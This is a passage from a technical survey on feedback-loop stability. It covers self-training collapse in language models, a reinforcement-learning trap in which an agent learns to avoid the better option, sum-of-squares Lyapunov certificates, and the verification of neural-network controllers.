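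Preventing collapse did not make the answers correct. Hwang and Hwang had chosen the MATH-500 problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them.

| MATH-500 subset | Before training | Trained without bonus | Trained with bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is correct | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| At least one of 32 answers is correct | not reported | 0.561 | 0.710 |
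| The answer that a separate scoring model picks from 32 is correct | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples, but single answers were barely better than before training. The scoring model did best with samples from the untrained model.

Exploration of this kind cannot correct a wrong majority, because the idealised loop treats all answers alike. If two answers had equal probabilities, they would stay equal, so one can never overtake the other, and a wrong answer that leads at the start stays ahead. In the ten-answer example, the uniform state is right 10% of the time. The committed state is right 76.5% of the time if the correct answer led at the start, and about 2.6% of the time if a wrong answer did. Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the loop, such as a verifier that can reject a popular wrong answer.

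### An agent that learns to avoid the better option

In the loop above, the model's answers determine its rewards. An agent's choices can also determine what it learns to perceive. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) construct a small task in which this feedback keeps an agent choosing the worse of two options.

The agent chooses option E with probability p and option S otherwise. It then observes two of three numbers and must reproduce both from an internal code. The code gives each number a direction in only two dimensions, so the three directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Two numbers whose directions are not at right angles distort each other when they appear together. After S, the agent sees numbers 1 and 3 or numbers 2 and 3. After E, it sees numbers 1 and 3 or numbers 1 and 2.

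Let gᵢⱼ measure the overlap between two directions, from zero for a right angle to one for a shared direction. Leaving out noise, S costs the agent g₁₃ + g₂₃ in errors and E costs it g₁₂ + g₁₃. The best code for the agent's own mixture of choices minimises

p·g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p)·g₂₃.

An agent that rarely chooses E loses little by letting numbers 1 and 2 share a direction, since it rarely sees them together. But this makes E costly whenever the agent does choose it. Suppose E pays a base reward of δ = 0.5 more than S. The returns are then:

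| Code fitted to | Return from S | Return from E |
|---|---|---|
| S only | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | −1 | 0.5 |

With its code fitted to S, the agent correctly finds that E is worse, but it would earn 0.5 instead of 0 if it switched to E and refitted its code.

Shi and colleagues assume that the code is always the best one for the current p. Under natural policy gradient, p then changes at the rate

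p(1 − p)[δ − D(p)],

where D(p) = g₁₂ − g₂₃ is the extra error that E currently causes. D is 1 when p is below 0.382 and −1 when p is above 0.618. In between it falls steadily, following

D(p) = ((1 − 2p)/4) · (1/(p²(1 − p)²) − 1).

For any δ between −1 and 1, D(p) therefore equals δ at exactly one point, p_δ. If p starts below p_δ, E looks worse and p falls to zero, and if it starts above, p rises to one. With δ = 0.5, p_δ is 0.436, so an agent that starts out choosing E 43% of the time ends up never choosing it, while one that starts at 44% ends up always choosing it.

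Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's return, measured with the code refitted at each p, rises along every path. The return is about −0.20 at the threshold and climbs from there to either 0 or 0.5. An agent heading for the worse option therefore improves the whole time, so its rising return does not show which way it is heading. This return plays the same role as F_c and has a local peak at each end of the range.

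### What moves the threshold

Making E more attractive by raising the reward lowers the threshold and narrows the bad basin, but only slightly while δ is below 1. The threshold is 0.487 when δ is 0.1 and 0.392 when δ is 0.9, and it never falls below 0.382 in this range. Once δ exceeds 1, the whole bad basin disappears at once.

Forcing the agent to try both options helps only if it has to try them very often. If it must choose each option with probability at least ε, then with δ = 0.5 it escapes the bad basin only when ε is above 0.436. Replay, which mixes stored experience into the code's training data, works more gradually. If the store contains equal amounts of E and S, drawing half of the training data from it lowers the threshold from 0.436 to 0.371. Removing the bad basin requires drawing about 87% of the data from the store.

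A developer can also penalise overlap between the directions directly. Once the penalty's strength exceeds 1, numbers 1 and 2 no longer share a direction exactly, even for an agent that always chooses S. But with δ = 0.5, the bad basin survives until the strength reaches 1.78, so a developer who looked for shared directions would conclude too early that the problem was solved.

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for varying its choices. With δ = 0.5 and a bonus of strength 0.2, an agent in the bad basin settles into choosing E about 7.6% of the time. Raising the strength to 2.5 removes both the bad basin and the good equilibrium, leaving a single attracting state in which the agent chooses E about 65% of the time. Its average return there, not counting the bonus, is about −0.03, slightly less than the 0 it would earn by always choosing S.

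The trap depends on limited capacity. A code with three dimensions can keep all three directions at right angles, so the two options no longer interfere. Letting the agent learn separate weights for reading the code helps less, because the trap still exists when δ is below 1/(1 + σ²)², where σ² is the amount of noise in the code. With σ² = 0.5 this limit is 0.44, low enough that the agent in the example is no longer trapped, but with less noise the trap returns.

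Shi and colleagues also trained neural networks with nonlinear encoders on the task, using sampled rewards and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a two-dimensional code, only 4 of the 100 runs that began by choosing E 9.5% of the time ended up choosing it more than half the time, while all 100 runs that began at 86% did. With a 64-dimensional code, every run from either start ended up favouring E. These results support the existence of two basins and the role of capacity. The two starting points are too far apart to locate the threshold, and the four runs that crossed over from the low start show that the boundary is less strict than in the exact model.

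### What made these basins calculable

In the two-option task, the state is a single number, so a continuous loop cannot go around a threshold, and finding the basins only requires finding where the rate of change switches sign. Hwang and Hwang's model has n probabilities, but their potential F_c rules out cycles, and the symmetry between answers reduces the search for equilibria to a quadratic equation. Their formula for the basin border still covers only starting points where one answer leads and the rest are equally probable.

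Most loops do not have a potential of this kind. For a flow to follow the steepest ascent of a potential in ordinary distance, its Jacobian must be symmetric at every state, so each variable must influence every other exactly as strongly as it is influenced in return. The loop with temporary growth fails this condition because v affects u but u does not affect v. Changing the training algorithm can also remove the potential. If exploration mixes the probabilities after each step of ordinary policy gradient, instead of entering through the training objective, then selection and exploration follow steepest ascent under different measures of distance, and Hwang and Hwang's potential no longer covers their combination.

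The state also has to determine its own future. In a real model, the answer probabilities for one question do not, because all the questions share the same weights. In the letter experiment, most questions committed to the same letter. Some switched to another letter after committing, which is impossible in the theory for a single question.

The calculation quickly gets harder when the code learns at a finite speed instead of adapting instantly, because the state then includes two angles as well as p. Shi and colleagues prove that both end states still attract nearby starts at any learning speed, and that the threshold becomes an equilibrium with one unstable direction. They do not give a formula for the basins of this three-variable loop.

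## Searching for certificates with sum-of-squares programs

If G and V are both polynomials, a computer can search for V. Lyapunov's theorem requires V to be positive away from the equilibrium and V(x) − V(G(x)) to be positive throughout a sublevel set. Checking whether a given polynomial ever goes negative is NP-hard for degree four and above, as Ahmadi and Parrilo note in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013). A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. A sum-of-squares program instead requires each polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stricter condition but much easier to check.

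### Turning squares into a matrix

List the monomials that may appear in the squares as a vector Z, and look for a symmetric matrix Q with p = ZᵀQZ. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, p is a sum of squares. For p = x⁴ − x² + 1 and Z = (1, x, x²), the obvious Q has 1, −1 and 1 on its diagonal, so it fails. But x² is both x times x and 1 times x², so we can move weight from one entry to the others:

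Q = [[1, 0, −1], [0, 1, 0], [−1, 0, 1]].

The eigenvalues are now 0, 1 and 2, and p = (x² − 1)² + x².

Finding such a Q means solving a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues and whose entries satisfy given linear equations. Here the equations require the coefficients on both sides to match. Solvers take time polynomial in the size of the program.

A failed search doesn't prove that no V exists, because a polynomial in two or more variables can be nonnegative everywhere without being a sum of squares. Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, is an example. This can't happen with one variable, where every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares.

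### Multipliers

V usually falls only near the equilibrium, so the program must ignore what happens outside the sublevel set V ≤ c. It does this with a multiplier s, which is itself a sum of squares, and requires that

V(x) − V(G(x)) − s(x)(c − V(x))

be a sum of squares. Inside the set, s(c − V) is at least zero, so V cannot rise. Outside, s(c − V) is zero or negative, so the condition permits V to rise. In practice one also subtracts a small term such as 10⁻⁶|x|², which forces V to fall strictly.

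For the example map and V = x², the drop in one round is 0.75x² − x⁴ − x⁶. Try s = ax² + x⁴. After subtracting s(c − x²), we are left with

(0.75 − ac)x² + (a − 1 − c)x⁴,

which is a sum of squares if neither coefficient is negative. So a must lie between 1 + c and 0.75/c. When c is 0.4, any a from 1.4 to 1.875 works. The range narrows as c rises and closes at c = 1/2, where a = 3/2 and nothing is left over:

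x² − (0.5x + x³)² = x²(x² + 3/2)(1/2 − x²).

This identity confirms the earlier result that V = x² certifies the whole basin. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out the brackets, without trusting the search that found it.

### Searching for V as well

When V is also unknown, the condition contains the product sV, and the pairs (s, V) that satisfy it no longer form a convex set. The usual remedy is to alternate. Biswas, Ignatyev and colleagues (2023), in *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, describe the procedure for continuous time, where the state follows x′ = f(x) and V falls if ∇V · f is negative. It starts from a quadratic V computed from the Jacobian, then repeats three steps:

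1. Keep V fixed, and raise c as far as some multiplier allows.
2. Keep V and c fixed, and find the largest β for which the set p(x) ≤ β fits inside V ≤ c. Here p is a shape function, a simple polynomial chosen in advance.
3. Keep c, β and the multipliers fixed, and find a new V that satisfies all the conditions.

If p is the squared distance to the equilibrium, √β is a certified radius, so maximising β raises the lower bound on r. *Impact of Reduced-Order Modelling on Sum-of-Squares Region-of-Attraction Certification*, a November 2026 paper on power converters, uses this shape function.

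The search can stall because the third step keeps multipliers that suited the old V. A much better V may need different ones, with no route to it through small improvements. It can also stall because the shape function has hit the edge of the basin. For example, under

x → 0.5x(1 + x),

the basin of zero runs from −2 to 1. With V = x² and c = 1, the drop in V is

(x²/2)(1 − x²) + (x(1 − x)/2)²,

a multiplier term plus a square, which certifies everything between −1 and 1. The set x² ≤ β cannot grow past 1, so a search that maximises β stops there. Yet V = x² + (2/3)x³ + (1/5)x⁴ with c = 28/15 covers the whole basin.

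Biswas and colleagues address this with several shape functions centred at different points. Their union theorem gives each shape its own multiplier and requires every shape to fit inside the same sublevel set of V, so that set can keep growing in one direction after it has reached the edge in another.

Biswas and colleagues tested the method on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard two-variable benchmark with a lopsided basin. With no shape function, the search certified a smaller region than the starting quadratic did. A single centred ellipse did better but nearly touched the basin's edge in two places and left a large area uncovered. Three rounds, each with three shifted ellipses, covered more than 99% of the basin in 129 iterations and 840 seconds. A three-variable system took 2,080 seconds for 52 iterations, or about 40 seconds per iteration compared with 6.5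 for the oscillator, partly because two of the rounds used fourteen shapes. The researchers chose the shapes and the angles that set their centres partly by trial and error.

Certifying a larger area does not always certify a larger radius. In the one-variable example, V = x² already certifies the true r, which is 1, and the better V only adds starting points on the side where the boundary is farther away. Shifted shapes help most when the direction of the deviations is known in advance.

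For a milder version of the same oscillator, *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) obtained an estimate that nearly matches the true boundary. Another option is to update V and the multipliers together. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) does this for nonconvex sum-of-squares problems, and its test cases include flight control of an F/A-18 aircraft.

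### Rational V

No polynomial can go to infinity at the edge of a bounded basin, as a maximal Lyapunov function does, but a ratio of polynomials can. For the example map,

V = x²/(0.5 − x²)

falls throughout the basin and becomes infinite at its edge.

Valmorbida and Anderson (2016), in *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions*, search for functions of the form V_N/(γ − R) in continuous time. Normally a single function V both defines a region the system cannot leave and decreases inside it. In their method, a polynomial R defines the region, as R ≤ γ, and V_N decreases inside it. The region therefore no longer has to be a sublevel set of V_N, and each round's estimate contains the previous one. In their predator–prey example, the certified region is strictly larger than any that a sublevel set of V_N could certify. In a three-variable example,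 they certified a region but found no rational V for it. They do not report what share of either basin they covered.

The test for R checks only that the flow points inwards on the boundary. This is enough in continuous time, because a path has to cross the boundary to leave R, but a repeated map can jump over the boundary. For example, the map x → 3x(1 − x²) sends both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 to zero, but it sends 0.577 to 1.155, which is outside the interval. For a self-update loop, one would have to prove that G sends the whole region into itself.

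### A convex program for repeated maps

Xue, Zhan and Li (2018), in *Robust Regions of Attraction Generation for State-Constrained Perturbed Discrete-Time Polynomial Systems*, work with repeated maps directly and avoid the product sV. They need a small certified region to start from, which a quadratic V can provide, and a bounded set X that the loop must not leave. They then look for a polynomial u that is at least 1 outside X, at least zero inside it, and satisfies

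u(x) − u(G(x)) ≥ g(x)(1 − u(x))

outside the small region, where g is a fixed polynomial that is positive away from the equilibrium. The set where u is below 1 is then a certified region.

Rearranging the inequality shows why, since each round multiplies 1 − u by at least 1 + g. If g is at least 0.1 outside the small region and the loop starts at u = 0.8, then 1 − u starts at 0.2 and grows by at least 10% a round. Since 1 − u can never exceed 1, the loop must enter the small region within 17 rounds.

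The multipliers in this program multiply only known polynomials, so a single semidefinite program finds u and the multipliers together. The method also allows for disturbances, and certifies only starts that return under every allowed disturbance. If the 0.5 in the example map could vary between 0.4 and 0.6 from round to round, only starts within 0.632 of zero would be certain to return. But the disturbances must vanish at the equilibrium, so the method does not cover a constant push such as the earlier ε.

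Under suitable assumptions, some sequence of solutions of rising degree approaches the true region in volume, though not necessarily in radius.

### Bounding the basin from outside

All these certificates give lower bounds on the basin. *Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems* (Henrion and Korda, 2012) gives upper bounds for continuous-time systems. There, the basin is the set of starts that can reach a target set at a fixed time T without leaving a bounded region.

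Their approach replaces individual paths with occupation measures, which record how much time a path spends in each part of the state space. A population of starting points has an initial distribution, a final distribution and an average occupation measure. For any smooth function v, the total of v over the final distribution minus its total over the initial one equals the rate of change of v added up over the average occupation measure. This equation, due to Liouville, is linear in the three measures even when the dynamics are not. Finding the largest population that reaches the target is therefore a linear program with infinitely many unknowns.

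The bound comes from the dual of this program, which looks for a function v that never rises along a path and is at least zero on the target at time T. A path that starts where v is negative cannot reach the target at time T, because v would have to rise on the way. Restricting v to polynomials and the inequalities to sums of squares gives one semidefinite program for each degree, with no alternation. As the degree rises, the bound's excess volume tends to zero.

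The same principle works by hand on the example map, without a time limit. For any whole number k, let

v(x) = x²ᵏ(0.5(1 + 1/k) − x²).

The function v peaks at x² = 0.5. Inside the basin x² shrinks and outside it grows, so v never rises. Since v is zero at the equilibrium, a loop that starts where v is negative can never return. This rules out every start beyond 1 for k = 1, beyond 0.866 for k = 2, and beyond 0.742 for k = 10. The limit approaches 0.707 as k grows. The true radius lies between these bounds and the one certified from inside.

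In Henrion and Korda's program, a start that returns after T counts as a failure, so an excluded start might still return later. *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems* (2012) instead bounds the set of failing starts from outside, so every start outside that bound is certain to succeed. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) uses occupation measures to find the starts from which a system can stay in a given region forever. It covers repeated maps as well as continuous time.

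### When no polynomial V exists

In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo gave a simple continuous-time system that returns to zero from everywhere but has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) writes it out as

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves global stability, but no polynomial V can. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) shows this by comparing V at two points on one path. A path that starts at (k, k) reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) at time log k, so a path from (10, 10) passes through about (8103, 1). V would have to be smaller at the second point for every k, but a polynomial grows only like a power of k at the first point and exponentially at the second. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* shows that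 ratios of polynomials fail for this system too.

This obstacle arises only far from the equilibrium. The Jacobian at zero is stable, so a quadratic V works nearby, as *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) points out. That paper also constructs a system with no polynomial V even locally. Liu and Fitzsimmons found a simpler case in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field With No Polynomial Lyapunov Function* (2026), with two variables and only cubic terms:

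r′ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ′ = r²

in polar coordinates. The distance r grows in some directions and shrinks in others, with a net loss over each full turn. A rational V exists for this system, but no polynomial one of any degree. The Jacobian at zero vanishes, so these local failures belong to the borderline case that linearization cannot settle.

*Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization* proves a positive result for less delicate systems, again in continuous time. Suppose the basin is bounded and has a sufficiently smooth maximal Lyapunov function, and deviations shrink exponentially inside each of that function's sublevel sets. Then for any ε above zero, some polynomial V certifies a region that comes within ε of every point in the basin. In the proof, the certified region contains a sublevel set of the maximal function, which can be chosen to contain any ball of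 radius less than r around the equilibrium. Polynomials can therefore certify a radius as close to r as we like.

The theorem does not limit the degree of V, and the paper only conjectures that its search algorithm converges. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) gives a limit for a bounded region where deviations shrink exponentially. The degree of V need not exceed 2q^(Nk−1), where q is the degree of the dynamics and N and k depend on how the system behaves. With cubic dynamics and Nk = 7, the bound is 1,458.

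A search at a fixed degree can miss a V that exists. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system that has a polynomial V of a certain degree, but the sum-of-squares program at that degree fails to find one. Raising the degree fixes this for systems whose terms all have the same degree, and for two-variable systems under a mild extra condition. They also construct two-variable cubic systems for which the lowest degree that works is arbitrarily high.

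### How hard is the question itself?

Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that, for cubic systems in continuous time, deciding whether an equilibrium is attracting is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays NP-hard even when all the coefficients are small. The same holds for deciding whether every starting point in a given ball returns to the equilibrium, which amounts to checking one proposed radius. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method answers these questions for every system, though particular systems can still be easy.

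Two papers from autumn 2026 go further, both for continuous time. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether small deviations stay small, even with the degree fixed and only five variables. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved the same for whether an equilibrium is attracting and for whether it is globally attracting, at every degree of three or more, given enough variables.

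Linearization still shows whether small deviations shrink, except in borderline cases, but it does not give the size of the basin. Korda also showed that global attraction is undecidable for systems of the form x′ = F(x) − x, where every term of F has the same high degree. Each of these systems behaves like x′ = −x close to zero, so small deviations die away, but no algorithm can determine for all of them whether the radius is infinite.

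Undecidability is an older result for repeated maps. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) recounts proofs for piecewise linear maps in two or more variables, and for maps that multiply the state by a matrix and then clip each coordinate to a fixed range.

These theorems rule out a method that always succeeds, so a search that finds no certificate may have to stop without an answer. They don't affect a certificate for one particular loop.

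### Rounding errors

Solvers work with rounded numbers, so the matrix Q they return matches the required coefficients only approximately and may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. Because of these errors, Q alone is not a rigorous proof.

The repair is to require the smallest eigenvalue of Q to exceed a positive margin. Suppose Q has N rows and every coefficient is correct to within δ. Adjusting each entry of Q by at most δ makes the coefficients exact and moves each eigenvalue by at most Nδ. If the smallest eigenvalue is larger than Nδ, an exact certificate exists, and one can confirm it using exact fractions. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the smallest eigenvalue must exceed about 7 × 10⁻⁷ when N is 66, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ when N is 5,151.

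The certificate for the full basin of the example map has no room at all, since nothing is left over at c = 1/2. At c = 0.49, the multiplier 1.51x² + 1.01x⁴ leaves

0.0101x² + 0.0151x⁴ + 0.01x⁶,

whose matrix has eigenvalues of at least 0.01. The certified radius drops only from 0.707 to 0.7. A search that pushes c to its limit tends to use up this room, so it is safer to stop a little short.

### The size of the matrix

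To write a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables as a sum of squares, Z generally has to contain every monomial up to degree d. The number of rows in Q is then the binomial coefficient (n + d choose d):

| Variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 8,008 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | about 1.7 billion |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | about 168 million | about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

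Repeated maps reach the right-hand columns sooner than continuous systems do. In continuous time, the degree of ∇V · f is the degree of V plus the degree of f, minus one. For a repeated map, the degree of V(G(x)) is the degree of V times the degree of G. With a quartic V and cubic dynamics, that is degree 6 in continuous time and 12 for a repeated map. The best case for a nonlinear loop is therefore the degree-four column, where V and G are both quadratic. Even then, 1,000 variables give a matrix with about 126 billion distinct entries, which take up a terabyte before the solver starts.

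We can reduce the computation by replacing the eigenvalue condition with a stricter one. One option is to require Q to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This guarantees that no eigenvalue is negative and turns the semidefinite program into a linear one, but it rejects some squares, such as (x + 2y)², whose matrix is [[1, 2], [2, 4]]. A looser option is to require Q to be a sum of matrices that each involve only two monomials and have no negative eigenvalues. This accepts (x + 2y)² but still rejects (x + y + z)². Both options reduce the computation per entry but not the number of entries, and both may certify a smaller region than the semidefinite program would, or none.

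Sparsity reduces the number of matrix entries. If 1,000 variables form a chain in which each one affects only its neighbours, the search for a certificate can use 998 overlapping groups of three consecutive variables. At degree four, each group needs a matrix with only 10 rows. This works only if the update map has that structure and the return can be proved with a V that is a sum of functions, each depending on one group.

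## Stability certificates for systems with a neural network inside

The network that controls a robot arm can have thousands of weights, far too many variables for a sum-of-squares program. Engineers can still certify the arm, because the weights stay fixed while it moves. The system they study is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), φ(x(t))),

where x describes the arm, the network φ chooses the motor torques, and f is the physics. For an arm with two joints, x has four variables, two angles and two speeds. The weights are constants in the formula for φ, like the 0.5 in the example map.

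In a self-update loop, the state is the network's weights and biases. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) certifies the stability of a two-joint arm whose controller has four layers of 64 neurons, with 12,930 weights and biases in total. The certificate covers a region in four dimensions. If the same network retrained itself, a certificate for that loop would have to cover a region in 12,930 dimensions, and the update map would be a training run instead of the physics of an arm. A proof that the arm returns to its resting position therefore does not show that a damaged controller would become a good one again.

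### Activation functions as polynomial constraints

Sum-of-squares programs need polynomials, and neural networks are usually not polynomials. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs y = max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. But three polynomial conditions describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

A ReLU neuron with input z and output y satisfies y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The equation forces y to be 0 or z, and the inequalities pick the larger. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) makes every neuron's output an extra variable and uses these conditions to link each layer to the one before.

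Smooth activation functions such as tanh satisfy no polynomial equation, so earlier methods enclosed their graphs between simple bounds. Proofs then also had to cover outputs the network never produces. Detailleur and colleagues propose substitutes with similar shapes. One of them, y = z/2 + √(c + z²/4), satisfies y(y − z) = c, which is the ReLU equation with a small positive constant in place of zero. A network trained with the substitutes can be described exactly, but describing one already trained with tanh still requires an error band.

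The program then searches for a V that decreases at every step, using a multiplier for each neuron's conditions. V can depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on x, so it can bend where the controller does.

Detailleur and colleagues show that this search can succeed for an unstable system. Under x → 2x, the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and it falls in every step that starts within 0.5 of zero, except at zero itself. It falls because V peaks at zero and the system moves away from that peak. To exclude such cases, they also require a region Q that the system never leaves. If V is never negative and falls by at least |x|² per step throughout Q, the squared distances from zero have a finite sum, so x must approach zero. Requiring the system to stay in Q also rules out a repeated map that jumps out of the region, which Valmorbida and Anderson's continuous-time test did not.

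Q is the set where a polynomial σ is at most α. The algorithm enlarges it by alternating:

1. Start with a quadratic σ computed from the Jacobian, and a small α.
2. Keep σ fixed, and raise α as far as the program allows.
3. Keep the multipliers that would form products with σ fixed, and search for a new σ and a larger α. The new region must contain the old one.
4. Return to step 2 until α stops growing.

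Every region along the way has its own proof, so one can stop at any point.

In their first example, a damped mass on a spring with a small neural controller, a quartic V proves that the equilibrium is globally attracting. The second example is unstable without control:

x₁ → x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂ → 1.05x₂ + 0.1u,

where u can range only from −1 to 1. Once x₂ reaches 2, no controller can bring the system back, because 1.05 × 2 − 0.1 is 2 again. Detailleur and colleagues trained a network with two layers of five ReLU neurons to imitate a more expensive controller, using 62,500 samples. They then adjusted its last layer so that zero was exactly an equilibrium. The algorithm stopped after seven rounds. The coefficients they publish imply that the system returns from every start within about 0.78 of zero, so the true radius lies between 0.78 and 2. They do not report computing times.

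Even this small network makes a large program. With two extra neurons to clip the output, there are 15 variables before each step and 15 after it. A full program of degree six would need a matrix with 5,456 rows. Detailleur and colleagues instead used only a sparse selection of terms. A longer version of the work, *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), notes that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single neuron.

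Both papers also cover networks with memory, such as recurrent ones, and include the memory in the state because it changes from step to step. The weights of a controller that keeps training would have to be part of the state for the same reason.

### Training a network to be V

V can itself be a neural network. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained V and the controller together by alternating between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce a penalty for sampled states where V is not positive or does not fall. The falsifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. Any state it finds is added to the learner's samples, and V becomes a certificate once the falsifier proves that no such state exists.

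Suppose the learner proposes V = x² for the example map on the region from −0.8 to 0.8. The falsifier might return x = 0.75, which the map sends to 0.797, so V rises from 0.563 to 0.635. No other V would work on this region, because the region contains a second equilibrium at 0.707, where V cannot fall. Either the region or the map has to change, and the region would have to shrink. Chang, Roohi and Gao could change the map because they were still training the controller.

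The proof must also be about the right equilibrium. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2019 method did not force the controller to give the output that holds the system at its target, so the target was not an equilibrium and the guarantee was unsound. Li and colleagues build the correct output into the controller's formula, so the controller gives that output at the target whatever its weights are.

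Counterexamples are good for repairing a V that is nearly right, but less useful for finding one. When Li and colleagues used only counterexamples on a cart that balances a pole, they never obtained a valid certificate. They succeeded in every run when they first trained V to satisfy Zubov's equation, whose solution W is below one inside the basin and equal to one outside it. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, give a version for repeated maps. Without disturbances, it is

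W(x) − W(G(x)) = (1 − exp(−Ψ(x))) · (1 − W(G(x))),

where Ψ is zero only at the equilibrium. With Ψ = x², the solution for the example map is about 0.013 at x = 0.1 and 0.94 at 0.7. Training penalises any gap between the two sides of the equation at sampled states. It also compares the network with values of W that come from running the loop for a limited number of rounds.

The choice of samples also matters. The final region for the cart and pole filled less than 1% of the training domain, so nearly all random samples missed it. With random sampling, Li and colleagues' method failed every time. They instead drew one batch from inside the current estimate of the basin and another from outside it.

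Some researchers choose part of V's form in advance. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), for example, defines V as the sum of a quadratic function and a neural network.

### Checking every state in a region

A trained V satisfies the conditions at the sampled states, but a certificate needs them to hold throughout the region. One way to check this is to split the region into small pieces and bound G and V on each. Suppose we want to prove that V = x² falls under the example map for every x from 0.6 to 0.7. On the whole interval, G(x) is at most 0.693 and x is at least 0.6, so these bounds don't prove that V falls. On the lower half, G(x) is at most 0.5996, so V falls. The upper half needs more splitting, and five pieces in total are enough to prove the claim for the whole interval. The method fails on any piece that contains zero, because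 V does not fall at zero itself. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which needs a separate local argument.

Many papers use dReal, a solver that either proves that no counterexample exists or returns a possible one, within a numerical tolerance. α,β-CROWN is often faster. It passes linear bounds through a network layer by layer and splits the region where the bounds are too loose. For the Van der Pol oscillator, Li and colleagues report 39,265 seconds with dReal and 3.94 seconds with their extended α,β-CROWN. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) reports 1,045 seconds and 20 seconds in the same comparison for another system. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network whose design limits how fast V can change. Its own checks took under a second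 for an inverted pendulum, while dReal timed out after an hour in two of four trials.

Yarbrough and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network V divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear plus a constant in each. V is therefore positive throughout a region if it is positive at the corners. Its gradient is constant within each region, so the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition is the system itself. The program lists the regions and checks them in parallel. One early candidate, with eight neurons, had sixteen regions. Ten failed the check and supplied new training examples.

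That candidate was for x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, the system from the previous section that has no polynomial V on the whole plane. A larger network passed every check on the square from −10 to 10 in 8.3 seconds. Its certificate covers only the starts in a sublevel set of V that fits inside the square, although Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole square as certified. Their checks do not show that paths stay inside the square. The path from (10, 10), for instance, goes far outside it before returning to zero, and this V does not prove the return.

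### How large the certified systems are

The largest results with a stated computing time come from two groups. Li and colleagues' times cover verification only.

| Source | System | State variables | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Controller 2 × 6, V 2 × 8 | V falls throughout a box | 11 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint arm | 4 | Controller 4 × 64, V 3 × 14 | V falls throughout a box, ±π/8 in each variable | 53 minutes |
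| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic | 10 | No controller, V 3 × 8 | V falls throughout the domain | 77 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | Trained controller and V | Certified region with volume of about 306 | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | Trained controller and V | The system cannot leave a region | 58 hours |

Here 4 × 64 means four layers of 64 neurons.

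The certified region for the cart and pole has a volume of 306, which is 330 times the best earlier result. A four-dimensional ball with that volume has a radius of 2.8, so the certified radius is at most 2.8 and could be far smaller if the region is long and thin. For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved only that the system stays in a region, not that it returns to the equilibrium. For a twelve-variable quadrotor, they ran the system from more than a million sampled starts and it returned every time, but a longer search often still found states where V failed to fall.

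The ten-variable epidemic is easier than its dimension suggests because infection levels cannot be negative. The disease-free equilibrium is therefore at a corner of the domain, and V has to work only where the levels are zero or positive. V could not certify a full ball around an equilibrium, because its first layer has only eight neurons. In a ten-dimensional space, some directions leave the inputs of all eight unchanged, so V would stay at zero along them. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* also has a ten-variable example, but supports it with numerical evidence instead of a proof.

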